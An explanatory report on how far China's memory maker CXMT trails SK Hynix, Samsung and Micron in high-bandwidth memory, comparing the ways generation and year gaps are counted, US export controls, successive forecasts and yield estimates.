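# How far China's CXMT trails SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in high-bandwidth memory

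## How an HBM gap is counted

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor and supplies data far faster than ordinary memory can. AI processors depend on it because they sit idle when data arrives too slowly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the business. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a newcomer to HBM based in Hefei, is trying to join them. It is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose to 10% in the second quarter of 2026 from 5% a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by 장 (2026) in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. US export controls restrict sales of foreign HBM to China, so Chinese designers of AI chips need a domestic supplier, and much policy and money depend on how far behind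 CXMT is.

Published estimates of CXMT's lag range from one to three generations and from two to eight years, sometimes within the same month. Some of that spread is real disagreement about CXMT, but much of it comes from people counting different things.

### What is in a stack

HBM stores data in a stack of DRAM dies, which are thin slices of silicon. Early stacks had four dies, and the tallest now have sixteen. To connect the dies, the manufacturer etches holes through each one and fills them with a conductor, forming through-silicon vias. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) gives their width as 3 to 5 micrometres and their depth as less than 100 micrometres. A base die at the bottom routes signals between the stack and the processor. The leaders bond the stack in different ways. Samsung and Micron press the dies together one at a time with a film between them, while SK Hynix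 heats the full stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which carries heat away better.

A company can be close behind on one of these parts and far behind on another. Zakaria expected CXMT to have no trouble with the vias but put its DRAM process three steps behind the leaders'. Up to HBM3E, memory makers could build the base die with their own DRAM processes. For HBM4, Samsung moved to a 4-nanometre logic process, the kind used to make processors. Micron stayed with a DRAM process, so Zakaria expected its product to be slower and thought its claim of 11 gigabits per second was probably misleading. A few months later, Micron (2026) announced volume shipments at over 11 gigabits per second, based on its own testing and validation with customers. Even specialists cannot always tell which component will hold a manufacturer back.

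### Bandwidth, and the series so far

Bandwidth is the amount of data a stack can move each second. It depends on two numbers, the width of the interface (how many data pins carry bits at once) and the speed of each pin:

bandwidth (GB/s) = width (bits) × speed per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

The 8 converts bits to bytes. For the three generations that matter most here:

- HBM3: 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s
- HBM3E, at its top speed: 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 GB/s
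- HBM4, at the standard speed: 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s

HBM3E is HBM3 with faster pins. HBM4 has a wider interface, but its standard pin speed is lower than that of the best HBM3E. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, set that speed at 8 Gb/s in April 2025, and manufacturers have since gone well past it. Samsung (2026) puts its HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s and says it can reach 13. At 13 Gb/s, the bandwidth works out to 3,328 GB/s, which matches Samsung's advertised 3.3 TB/s.

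The table lists the whole series. Speeds come from JEDEC's standards and, for the "E" versions and the newest products, from the manufacturers. Dates come from company announcements where these exist. A dash means there is no clear public start date.

| Generation | Width (bits) | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1,024 | 1 | 128 GB/s | 2013 (first produced) | – | – |
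| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 GB/s | – | January 2016 | – |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | up to 3.6 | 461 GB/s | July 2020 | first half of 2020 (planned) | – |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | June 2022 | 2023 | apparently skipped |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 to 9.6 | about 1.2 TB/s | March 2024 | by October 2024 | February 2024 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 (standard), 11 to 13 (products) | 2 TB/s (standard), 2.8 to 3.3 TB/s (products) | September 2025 or second quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | first quarter of 2026 |
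| HBM4E | 2,048 | 14 to 16 | 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s | 2027 (planned) | first half of 2027 (planned) | 2027 (planned) |

Micron seems to have skipped HBM3 and ended up slightly ahead of SK Hynix on the next generation, HBM3E. A Micron vice president endorsed the HBM3 standard in JEDEC's announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted, but there is no sign that the company ever shipped HBM3 in volume. In July 2023 it sent customers samples of "HBM3 Gen2", which it later renamed HBM3E and began producing in volume in February 2024. A company that is three generations behind therefore doesn't necessarily have to produce every generation in between to catch up.

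### Which generations?

The Korean industry counts every row of that table as a generation. HBM is the first, HBM2 the second, HBM2E the third, HBM3 the fourth, HBM3E the fifth, HBM4 the sixth and HBM4E the seventh. Others count by the whole number in the name, so HBM3 and HBM3E are one generation and HBM4 starts the next. Micron's old name for HBM3E, "HBM3 Gen2", fits this second method. The method also has a technical basis, since the interface stayed the same width from HBM to HBM3E and doubled only with HBM4. For a buyer of AI chips, the Korean count is arguably more useful because HBM3E moves 50% more data than HBM3.

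DRAM nodes are counted separately from HBM generations. A node is a generation of the process that makes the DRAM die, and the sequence runs 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β, 1γ (Samsung and SK Hynix write the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c). Companies can build the same HBM generation on different nodes. Samsung makes HBM4 with 1c dies, while Micron (2025) built its HBM4 samples on 1β, one node older. The two counts are easy to confuse because Samsung describes 1c as its sixth-generation 10-nanometre-class process, and HBM4 is the sixth generation of HBM.

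The size of the gap in late 2025 depended heavily on how it was counted. Zakaria then placed CXMT at HBM2, while the leaders were selling HBM3E and about to move to HBM4. On the Korean count, CXMT was three generations behind HBM3E and four behind HBM4. By whole version numbers, it was one behind HBM3E and two behind HBM4. In DRAM nodes, it was three behind, at 1z against 1γ. Zakaria described the gap as "more than two generations", which fits several of these counts. An estimate of "two generations" means very little unless it lists the generations in between and names the leaders' product it is measured against.

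The gap also depends on which Korean product CXMT is measured against. The benchmark today is HBM4 if only products in mass production count, but HBM4E if samples count too. Counting samples adds one Korean generation to the gap, even though nothing has changed at CXMT.

### What "years behind" leaves open

A gap in generations often can't be converted into years. SK Hynix started making HBM2E in July 2020, HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024, so one Korean generation has been worth a little under two years. But *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) put CXMT one product generation behind the Korean makers and three to five years behind in production technology. Both can be true because the generation gap is based on which product a company has begun to make, and the gap in years is a judgement of how well the company makes it.

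A gap given in years must also specify which milestone it measures, since a memory product passes several. The manufacturer develops the product, sends samples to customers, may start small-volume risk production before everything is settled, and begins mass production. Customers qualify the product, or approve it for their own chips. Large volumes come later still. The order varies, and a manufacturer may begin mass production before its main customer has approved the product.

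Even SK Hynix, the company with the longest record in HBM, reached these points months apart with HBM4. It shipped samples of 12-high stacks, which contain twelve DRAM dies, in March 2025 (The Star, *SK Hynix says readying HBM4 production as it seeks to retain lead*, 2025). Financial News reported that by September the company had finished development and set up mass production, with shipments to follow in the fourth quarter. In January 2026, one of its presidents told investors that it had been mass-producing the volumes customers wanted since that September (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung formalizes first mass production and shipment of HBM4*). But on its July 2026 earnings call, the company dated the start of HBM4 mass production to the second quarter of 2026 (Song and Choi, *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027*, 2026).

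Perhaps SK Hynix meant that its production line was ready in the first case and that it had reached full-scale output in the second. Either way, a forecaster's choice between the two start dates changes CXMT's future lag on HBM4 by seven months or more. Measuring from the March 2025 samples adds another half year.

"Mass production" also has no agreed minimum yield (the share of units that meet the specification). 장 relays a claim from a Chinese technology site that Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM3E yields were only 10 to 20% when they started mass production in 2024. Industry estimates now put them around 70%. Neither company publishes its yields, so the claim is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, the leaders themselves announced mass production at yields far below today's.

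### Which leader?

The three leaders reach milestones at different times, and Samsung's HBM3E is the clearest example. In February 2024 Samsung announced that it had developed the industry's first 12-high HBM3E, which put it ahead in development, but it lacked approval from Nvidia, the largest buyer. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption; Samsung disputed this and said that testing was going smoothly. SK Hynix began mass production of its own 12-high HBM3E in September 2024. By October Samsung was also mass-producing HBM3E, as it told investors, but was still not supplying it for Nvidia's most important products. Korean newspapers did not report that the 12-high version had passed Nvidia's tests until September 2025, about eighteen months after Samsung had announced it.

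Through most of 2025, estimates of how far a Chinese company trailed "the Korean makers" depended heavily on whether they used SK Hynix or Samsung, and on whether they took Nvidia's approval into account. That approval is an awkward measure for CXMT because its likely customers are Chinese chip designers, whose tests may differ from Nvidia's.

Elapsed time and catch-up time are also easy to confuse. Elapsed time is the lag between the date SK Hynix reached a milestone and the date another company reached it. Catch-up time is a forecast of how long the follower needs to get to where the leaders are today. In September 2025, Samsung was a year behind SK Hynix on 12-high HBM3E, measured from SK Hynix's start of mass production to Nvidia's reported approval of Samsung's product. Five months later, Samsung was shipping HBM4 and said it was the first in the industry to do so, which means it took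 a few months to catch up despite the one-year lag.

Samsung could do that because it already had an advanced DRAM process and its own logic foundry. CXMT cannot buy some of the machines that later generations require, so its catch-up could easily take much longer than the elapsed lag. A company that needs four years to make the present HBM4 will still be two generations behind when it succeeds, if the leaders keep releasing a new generation roughly every two years.

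### Where the leaders stand

As of late 2026, all three leaders sell HBM4 in volume, but none has announced mass production of HBM4E. Samsung said in February that it had started HBM4 mass production and shipped commercial products. Micron began volume shipments in the first quarter, a quarter earlier than planned, according to Financial News (2026).

Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters and reached 60% of its HBM revenue, according to a report on its October earnings call by 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. SK Hynix expects its HBM4 to pass HBM3E in shipments and revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung therefore moved first as measured by HBM4's share of HBM revenue, although SK Hynix claims it started mass production earlier.

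The order at the top may have changed too. SK Hynix held 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but by October the research firm Bernstein was estimating that Samsung had overtaken it in the third quarter (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). SK Hynix responded that its HBM4 yields were above plan. Samsung's semiconductor chief warned executives not to take HBM4 as proof of a full recovery, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*.

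The Korean companies are between sampling and production on HBM4E. 第一财经's *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026) reports that Samsung sent out 12-high samples running at 14 Gb/s per pin on May 29, and that SK Hynix followed on June 18 with 12-high samples running at up to 16 Gb/s. An industry official cited in ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026) stressed at the time that neither company had announced customer approval or volume production. The Korean newspaper Hankyung has since reported that Samsung's version passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September. Samsung had not confirmed this by early October, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. SK Hynix is aiming for full-scale production in 2027, and Micron expects to increase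 its output over the same year.

Stack height is no longer a reliable sign of progress. Samsung and SK Hynix already make 12-high stacks, but they are preparing to ship 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. SK Hynix told investors that some customers want shorter stacks because memory is so scarce, and that their orders come to more than twice what it can supply.

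## 2024 to April 2025: HBM2 production and the first estimates

In May 2024 Potkin and Baptista, in *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*, reported for Reuters that CXMT had developed sample HBM chips with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese chip packaging and testing company. The report relied on three anonymous sources briefed on the matter, two of whom said CXMT was showing the samples to clients. Neither company responded to Reuters. The sources said China was then focusing on HBM2, which Samsung had been making since 2016. Patent records gave the report some independent support, since CXMT had filed almost 130 HBM-related patents, more than half of them published in the first months of 2024.

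The same article carried the longest estimate of the period. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, thought Chinese chipmakers trailed their rivals in HBM by a decade. That figure is hard to derive from the product dates, since Samsung's HBM2 was eight years old by then and the first HBM was eleven. Chiou was also talking about the whole Chinese industry, so his estimate is probably best read as a general impression.

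### Was it mass production?

By August, reports went further and claimed that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2. TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) relayed the claim from Tom's Hardware, which cited industry sources. The article cautioned that the yield was uncertain. TrendForce is a market research firm, but its news desk works separately from its researchers, so the article summarized other people's reporting and was not a TrendForce estimate.

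The August story put CXMT about two years ahead of the expected timeline, which seems generous. The 2026 date being cited came from Reuters, whose sources gave it as the target of a separate group led by Huawei. Nikkei had estimated that CXMT would need one to two years from buying the equipment to reach mass production. CXMT reportedly began buying in February 2024, so by that estimate mass production would start between early 2025 and early 2026. If the August story was right, CXMT was six to eighteen months ahead of Nikkei's estimate.

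The earlier account of mass production in August may have been wrong. On December 30, TrendForce's *Chinese DRAM Giant CXMT Reportedly Achieves 80% DDR5 Yield* (2024) relayed reports that CXMT was still sampling HBM2 with customers and would start low-volume production by mid-2025. These reports, which drew on an unnamed analyst, also said that CXMT had started acquiring its HBM2 equipment only in the third quarter of 2024. If so, it could not have been mass-producing HBM2 with that equipment in August. The earlier sources may have been describing a pilot line that made the samples, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

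It is equally unclear who CXMT's customers were. The December item reported that Huawei's Ascend 910 series of AI chips relied on CXMT's HBM, which is hard to reconcile with a product still in sampling. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a different account in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung.

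Later evidence suggests that CXMT was making little HBM. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) used the company's stock-market filings to estimate its use of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. They estimated that at the end of 2025, more than a year after HBM2 production reportedly began, HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month, or less than 2%.

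TrendForce's news items reported that CXMT had reached HBM2 while its rivals were mass-producing HBM3 and HBM3E, but they didn't estimate the lag in years. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published in December 2024, also gave no estimate. It noted that CXMT had been open about its plans for HBM2 and that some reports had production already under way, and it focused on whether CXMT could keep buying the tools to go further. In February 2025, DIGITIMES covered work by Seoin Baek of Hanyang University in Seoul. Baek's team found that Chinese institutions published 169 research papers on HBM in 2023, against 67 from South Korea, though paper counts reflect research effort and are a poor guide to manufacturing ability. Baek predicted that a decade-long memory gap could shrink to a few years.

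### What Washington restricted

In December 2024 the US government restricted China's access to foreign HBM and to the equipment CXMT would need to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, issued the rule as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It took effect on December 2, but exporters had until the end of the month to comply with the controls on HBM and chipmaking tools.

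The rule sorts HBM by a new measure, memory bandwidth density:

density (GB/s per mm²) = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) puts the threshold at 2, while CSIS puts it at 3.3. Under the regulations, control starts above 2, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets approved exporters sell stacks below 3.3 under certain conditions.

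An HBM2 stack at 256 GB/s falls between the two numbers if its area is roughly 78 to 128 square millimetres. An HBM2E stack at 461 GB/s would need about 140 square millimetres or more to qualify for the exception. Officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2, but only with strict checks, and buyers could not put it into AI chips. The exception was therefore of little use to Chinese designers of AI chips. The rule did not cover HBM already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, a cut-down AI chip with HBM3, until Washington required a licence for that too in April 2025.

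The controls on tools left a large gap. The rule restricted sales of advanced equipment to all of China, including equipment for making through-silicon vias, and extended US jurisdiction to many tools made abroad. But it barred sales of a much longer list of tools only to particular companies on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign firms. Commerce added 140 entities to that register but left CXMT off, which CSIS criticised as a serious omission. CXMT had also been stocking up since the start of the year.

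### From six to eight years to three to four

Ray Wang, an analyst based in Washington, published two estimates of CXMT's lag. In December 2024, *Export Controls and HBM* put China "roughly 6 to 8 years or three generations" behind. In April 2025, *Mapping China's HBM Advances* halved this to three to four years.

Both estimates come from subtracting one date in the table from another. Wang gives the dates for HBM2 and for CXMT's plans, and the April figures match SK Hynix's start dates for HBM3 and HBM3E. The last column uses the Korean count of generations.

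| CXMT product | Status when Wang wrote | CXMT date | Leader's date | Years behind | Leaders' newest product at CXMT's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Reportedly in production | 2024 | 2016 (Samsung) | 8 | HBM3E, three generations ahead |
| HBM2 | Reportedly in production | 2024 | 2018 (SK Hynix) | 6 | HBM3E, three generations ahead |
| HBM3 | Planned | 2026 | 2022 (SK Hynix) | 4 | HBM4, two generations ahead |
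| HBM3E | Planned | 2027 | 2024 (SK Hynix) | 3 | HBM4E (planned), two generations ahead |

The estimated lag fell because the comparison switched from a product CXMT was reportedly making to products it hoped to make. In April 2025 its only reported HBM product was still HBM2, on which it remained six to eight years behind. If the December report of low-volume production in mid-2025 was the accurate one, the HBM2 lag was seven to nine years.

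That doesn't make the April estimate wrong. Wang was trying to measure whether CXMT was catching up, and a follower is catching up if it starts each new product sooner after the leader than it did the last one. But the three- and four-year gaps depended on CXMT keeping to its schedule, while the six- and eight-year gaps had supposedly already happened. The headline blurred this difference by putting CXMT "now" three to four years behind. Even on schedule, CXMT would have been two generations behind in 2027, because the leaders planned to be on HBM4E by then.

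The December article gave six to eight years as CXMT's elapsed lag. Wang also expected CXMT to need that long to catch up with the most advanced HBM of the day, and warned that the new restrictions could make it longer. The forecast would hold if CXMT moved at the leaders' earlier pace, since Samsung took eight years to get from HBM2 to HBM3E and SK Hynix took six. That would have put CXMT's HBM3E between 2030 and 2032. The forecast was far too late for the start of production, since reports of CXMT producing HBM3E came in late 2026.

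### The evidence behind the lower estimate

Wang's best physical evidence was about ordinary DRAM. In January 2025, *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, from the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, described a Gloway memory module that the firm had bought and analysed. The module contained DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, made on CXMT's G4 process. These were the first G4 chips anyone had seen on the market. TechInsights judged CXMT to be three years behind the three leaders in DRAM, but this estimate did not cover HBM.

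G4 matters for HBM because it is roughly equivalent to the leaders' 1z node. Wang pointed out that manufacturers use 1y and 1z dies in HBM2E and HBM3, so CXMT seemed able to make the right kind of die for HBM3. Earlier, TechInsights' *HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) Technology Trend* described CXMT as developing its HBM dies on the older G1 and G3 processes. CXMT's DDR5 was about as dense as the leaders' chips of 2021, but its dies were larger, so fewer fit on each wafer, and the yield was unverified.

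HBM3E looked more difficult for CXMT. Wang associated it with the 1α and 1β nodes, which are harder to reach without extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced way to print chip patterns. China cannot buy EUV machines. Micron had reached 1α without them in 2021, but it had far more experience than CXMT and free access to every other tool.

The HBM3E date came from Hyundai Motor Securities, a Seoul brokerage, which said that CXMT planned mass production in 2027. Wang qualified the resulting three-year gap with "if true". Analysts at SEMICON China, a trade show in March 2025, gave the estimate some support by noting that Chinese HBM firms were mainly aiming for the HBM3E specification, though Wang acknowledged that this was very different from meeting it.

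The plan skipped HBM2E for what Wang described as commercial reasons. Most Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, already had HBM2E, so there would be little demand for CXMT's version by the time it was ready. Nvidia had also sold more than a million H20s in China, and Chinese designers needed HBM3 or better to compete with them. The reasoning is sensible, but it meant CXMT would attempt HBM3 without the practice of making HBM2E in volume.

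The body of Wang's April article was more cautious than its headline. Its "more realistic assessment" was that CXMT would reach HBM3 in the first half of 2026, which supports a gap of about four years. Wang thought it was too early to predict HBM3E firmly, but considered a launch in 2025 or 2026 unlikely. The late-2026 production reports went against that too. Public data was scarce, and Korean analysts had told Wang they faced the same problem. CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to keep running through 2026 or 2027, but US toolmakers' maintenance staff had been told to leave its plants. Even if CXMT launched HBM3 or HBM3E, the product might perform badly, as Samsung's trouble with HBM3E had shown.

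The estimate's most important caveat, in a note at the end, is that Wang had not examined through-silicon vias, bonding or the other steps that turn DRAM dies into HBM. Wang believed these steps would give Chinese firms less trouble than the DRAM process, but by June 2026, Wang and colleagues were describing die stacking as the major remaining obstacle to CXMT's HBM.

### An earlier forecast that failed

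Wang's April article also cited a much bolder projection from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Patel, Koch and Xie (2024) made it in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, a long engineering-conference round-up published on January 3, 2024, four months before Reuters reported any samples. They expected CXMT's HBM3E to ship in mid-2025, which Wang softened to "could begin shipping".

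The one-sentence forecast followed a discussion of an experimental CXMT transistor and the company's equipment budget, neither of which is much evidence of whether it could stack dies. In the sentence before the forecast, Patel and colleagues put CXMT only a year behind on most commercial types of DRAM. Shipping HBM3E in mid-2025 would have put CXMT about fifteen months behind SK Hynix, so they may simply have applied the DRAM gap to HBM. Estimates of the HBM lag published in the first half of 2024 therefore ranged from little more than one year to Chiou's ten.

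CXMT's HBM3E did not appear by mid-2025. In June 2026, CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 reliably, according to a SemiAnalysis report that Patel and Xie also co-wrote.

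## May 2025 to July 2026: HBM3 samples, slipping dates and disputed readiness

In May 2025, Counterpoint Research cut its forecast of CXMT's output for the year (*Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 11*, 2025). CXMT was having trouble with high-κ metal gates, which use different transistor materials to make DRAM faster and reduce leakage. Other memory makers had adopted them around the 1z node, which CXMT had just reached.

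In June, Liang and Li's *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap* gave the same 2027 date for HBM3E that Wang had used in April. HBM3 was to come first. DIGITIMES's *CXMT's surprise HBM3 sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert*, also from June, said CXMT would deliver HBM3 samples by late 2025 and then move to mass production.

### How the gap became two years

In September 2025 the estimated gap shrank to two years. Chen, in *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*, took the figure from the Korean outlet Business Post, which relied on SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made the original forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article about why Huawei could not make more AI chips. They thought it "likely" that CXMT would be able to produce HBM3E in 2026. SK Hynix had started two years earlier, in 2024.

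SemiAnalysis had forecast only what CXMT would probably be able to produce, but in DIGITIMES's later version of the story, CXMT was targeting mass production. Patel and colleagues were much less optimistic about volume, expecting CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They noted that CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

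This was SemiAnalysis's second date for CXMT's HBM3E, and it proved more accurate than the first, which was mid-2025. CXMT reportedly began making HBM3E in 2026, but The Investor describes this as small-volume production. The two-year gap therefore compares mass production at SK Hynix with an earlier stage, small-volume production, at CXMT.

### Samples, then a delay

In October, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners. It said CXMT would mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. It put CXMT three to four years behind, a return to Wang's figure after DIGITIMES had reported a two-year gap a month earlier.

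Samples show that a company can build some working stacks, but not how many it had to throw away. DIGITIMES had conflicting information about CXMT's yield. Its sources said the yield was below top-tier standards, while unnamed reports put it only narrowly behind Samsung's.

In January 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* cited a Korean report that mass production was still planned for that year. The outlet had little doubt that Chinese companies could mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but expected stacking and assembly problems to limit supply.

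By April CXMT had delayed HBM3 from the first half of 2026 to the second, according to a ZDNet Korea report that Mujtaba relayed in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The product was still in testing, and CXMT had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies for a sample run. One industry source doubted that mass production would start in 2026 at all, and Tsai made that doubt the headline of a DIGITIMES article, *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. The sources are anonymous again, but the absence of orders is better evidence than a roadmap, because a manufacturer has to buy materials before it can produce in volume.

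| Reported in | Source | HBM3 mass production | HBM3E |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Wang | 2026 | 2027 |
| June 2025 | Liang and Li | – | 2027 launch |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | – | production "likely" in 2026 |
| October 2025 | DIGITIMES | 2026 | development finished in 2027 |
| January 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 2026 | – |
| April 2026 | Mujtaba | second half of 2026, or later | – |

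SK Hynix started mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022. If CXMT had started in the first half of 2026, it would have been up to four years behind on that product. The new schedule made the gap four to four and a half years, and a start in 2027 would make it longer.

### Where CXMT might have to stop

Most forecasters tried to predict when CXMT would reach its next product. In the late-2025 analysis of Chinese HBM, Zakaria instead asked how far CXMT could go before export controls stopped it, which depends on the part of the stack.

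For the DRAM dies, Zakaria judged CXMT's 1z process good enough for anything up to HBM3. Going further means shrinking the memory cells. The hardest step is making two electrical contacts in each cell that reach the transistor without touching a wire buried beside it. CXMT has to print these with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which is older and coarser than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) but can produce finer lines if the patterning steps are repeated. Micron reached 1β this way, and even at 1γ it uses EUV for only one layer. Zakaria therefore expected CXMT to reach 1β and stall at 1γ.

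Zakaria cites estimates that EUV saves 3 to 5% of yield at advanced nodes and removes 20 to 30% of the process steps. Those estimates alone suggest that 1γ without EUV would be expensive but not impossible. Micron's behaviour is stronger evidence of a hard limit, because the company put off EUV for as long as it could and still adopted it at 1γ.

Zakaria was less worried about the other steps in making the dies. Chinese toolmakers already sell etching and deposition equipment, and the trouble with high-κ metal gates looked like something CXMT could solve with practice. Bonding could slow CXMT down for a while. Chen and Li, in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*, reported in November 2025 that CXMT would use SK Hynix's bonding method, MR-MUF. SK Hynix has exclusive rights to the moulding compound it spent years developing for this method with the Japanese company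 Namics, so CXMT needs another supplier. Zakaria cited some experts who doubted that CXMT's HBM3 yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026.

The base die becomes a problem at HBM4. The best HBM4 base dies use logic processes of 5 nanometres or below, which SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't produce at a reasonable yield. Allen, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years without EUV and might stay there for years more. Zakaria thought CXMT could use a 12-nanometre logic die, or make the base die on a 1β DRAM process as Micron had, with roughly 10% less bandwidth. That estimate may be too pessimistic, given the speeds Micron has since announced, but Micron knows its 1β process far better than CXMT would.

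To make HBM4E, CXMT would need both DRAM dies beyond 1β and a more advanced base die. Even Micron has turned to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for the base die. CXMT might legally be able to order from TSMC, but experts told Zakaria that TSMC could refuse for political reasons.

If this is right, the gap could narrow for a few years and then widen again. Up to 1β, CXMT is following a route that Micron has shown is possible without EUV, so it can plausibly move faster than the leaders did. After that it would need EUV machines, which it can't buy. If it got stuck at HBM4 while the leaders kept releasing a new generation every two years, it would fall another generation behind with each release. We therefore can't infer much about the lag on HBM4E from a shorter lag on HBM3E than on HBM3.

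Shim Dae-yong, a Dong-A University professor who spent 26 years at SK Hynix, thought the gap might already have begun to widen. He said China was more than five years behind in memory, according to TrendForce's *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years* (2026), a February news item based on a Korea Herald report. Three days earlier, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) had put the HBM3 technology CXMT was developing three to four years behind the leaders.

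Shim's figure covers memory in general, and Shim puts the EUV limit at 1β, one node earlier than Zakaria does. Micron builds HBM4 from 1β dies, so CXMT would get into serious trouble at HBM4 if Shim is right, but not until HBM4E if Zakaria is right. Micron's record supports Zakaria's view of what is physically possible, though Shim is probably right that yields would suffer.

Both arguments depend on China having no EUV machines. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built one with the help of former engineers from the Dutch manufacturer ASML and parts from older ASML machines. Reliable mass production of memory with such machines could take years to achieve, but it would remove the main reason to expect a permanent stall.

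### Parity or struggle?

Two accounts in June 2026 differed sharply on CXMT's HBM3. At the start of the month, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that CXMT had matched the Korean makers on HBM3, though it put China three years and three generations behind in HBM overall. Zafar relayed the report in *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years*. On June 23, Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judged that CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 steadily and was having even more trouble with 12-high.

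By the Korean count, the gap was three generations measured against HBM4E, which Samsung had begun sampling days earlier, and two measured against HBM4, the newest product then in mass production. Counting DRAM nodes from 1z to 1γ also gives three, and Zafar's wording ("memory production") could refer to nodes.

The three-year figure is just as ambiguous. It matches the time since Samsung began mass-producing HBM3 in 2023, but SK Hynix had started a year earlier. It also matches a common estimate of CXMT's lag in ordinary DRAM, which The Korea Times (2026) put at around three years that same week.

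"Parity" seems to have meant that CXMT could make HBM3, since the Seoul Economic Daily's sources conceded that yield was still a constraint. If so, the two accounts mostly agree on the facts. SemiAnalysis's account is more useful for judging the gap because the firm tries to estimate how much CXMT could supply.

### What a 25% yield means

Wang and colleagues modelled the yield of 8-high HBM3 in two stages. The front-end yield is the share of dies that pass testing on the wafer, and the back-end yield is the share of stacks that survive assembly:

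overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%

If CXMT makes 1,000 HBM dies, about 350 pass, enough for 44 stacks of eight. Around 31 of those stacks work, and they contain roughly 245 of the original dies.

In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses more yield at the front end than in stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. They put the normal yield for ordinary DRAM on a mature 1z process at 85 to 90%. If CXMT's HBM dies reached 85%, the overall yield would rise to about 60%, whereas perfect stacking would raise it only to 35%.

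Stacking reduces yield more as stacks get taller. If every added die carries the same risk, a 70% yield for eight dies implies about 59% for twelve, and the overall yield drops to around 20%. Wang and colleagues also expected a lower yield for 12-high stacks but did not give a figure.

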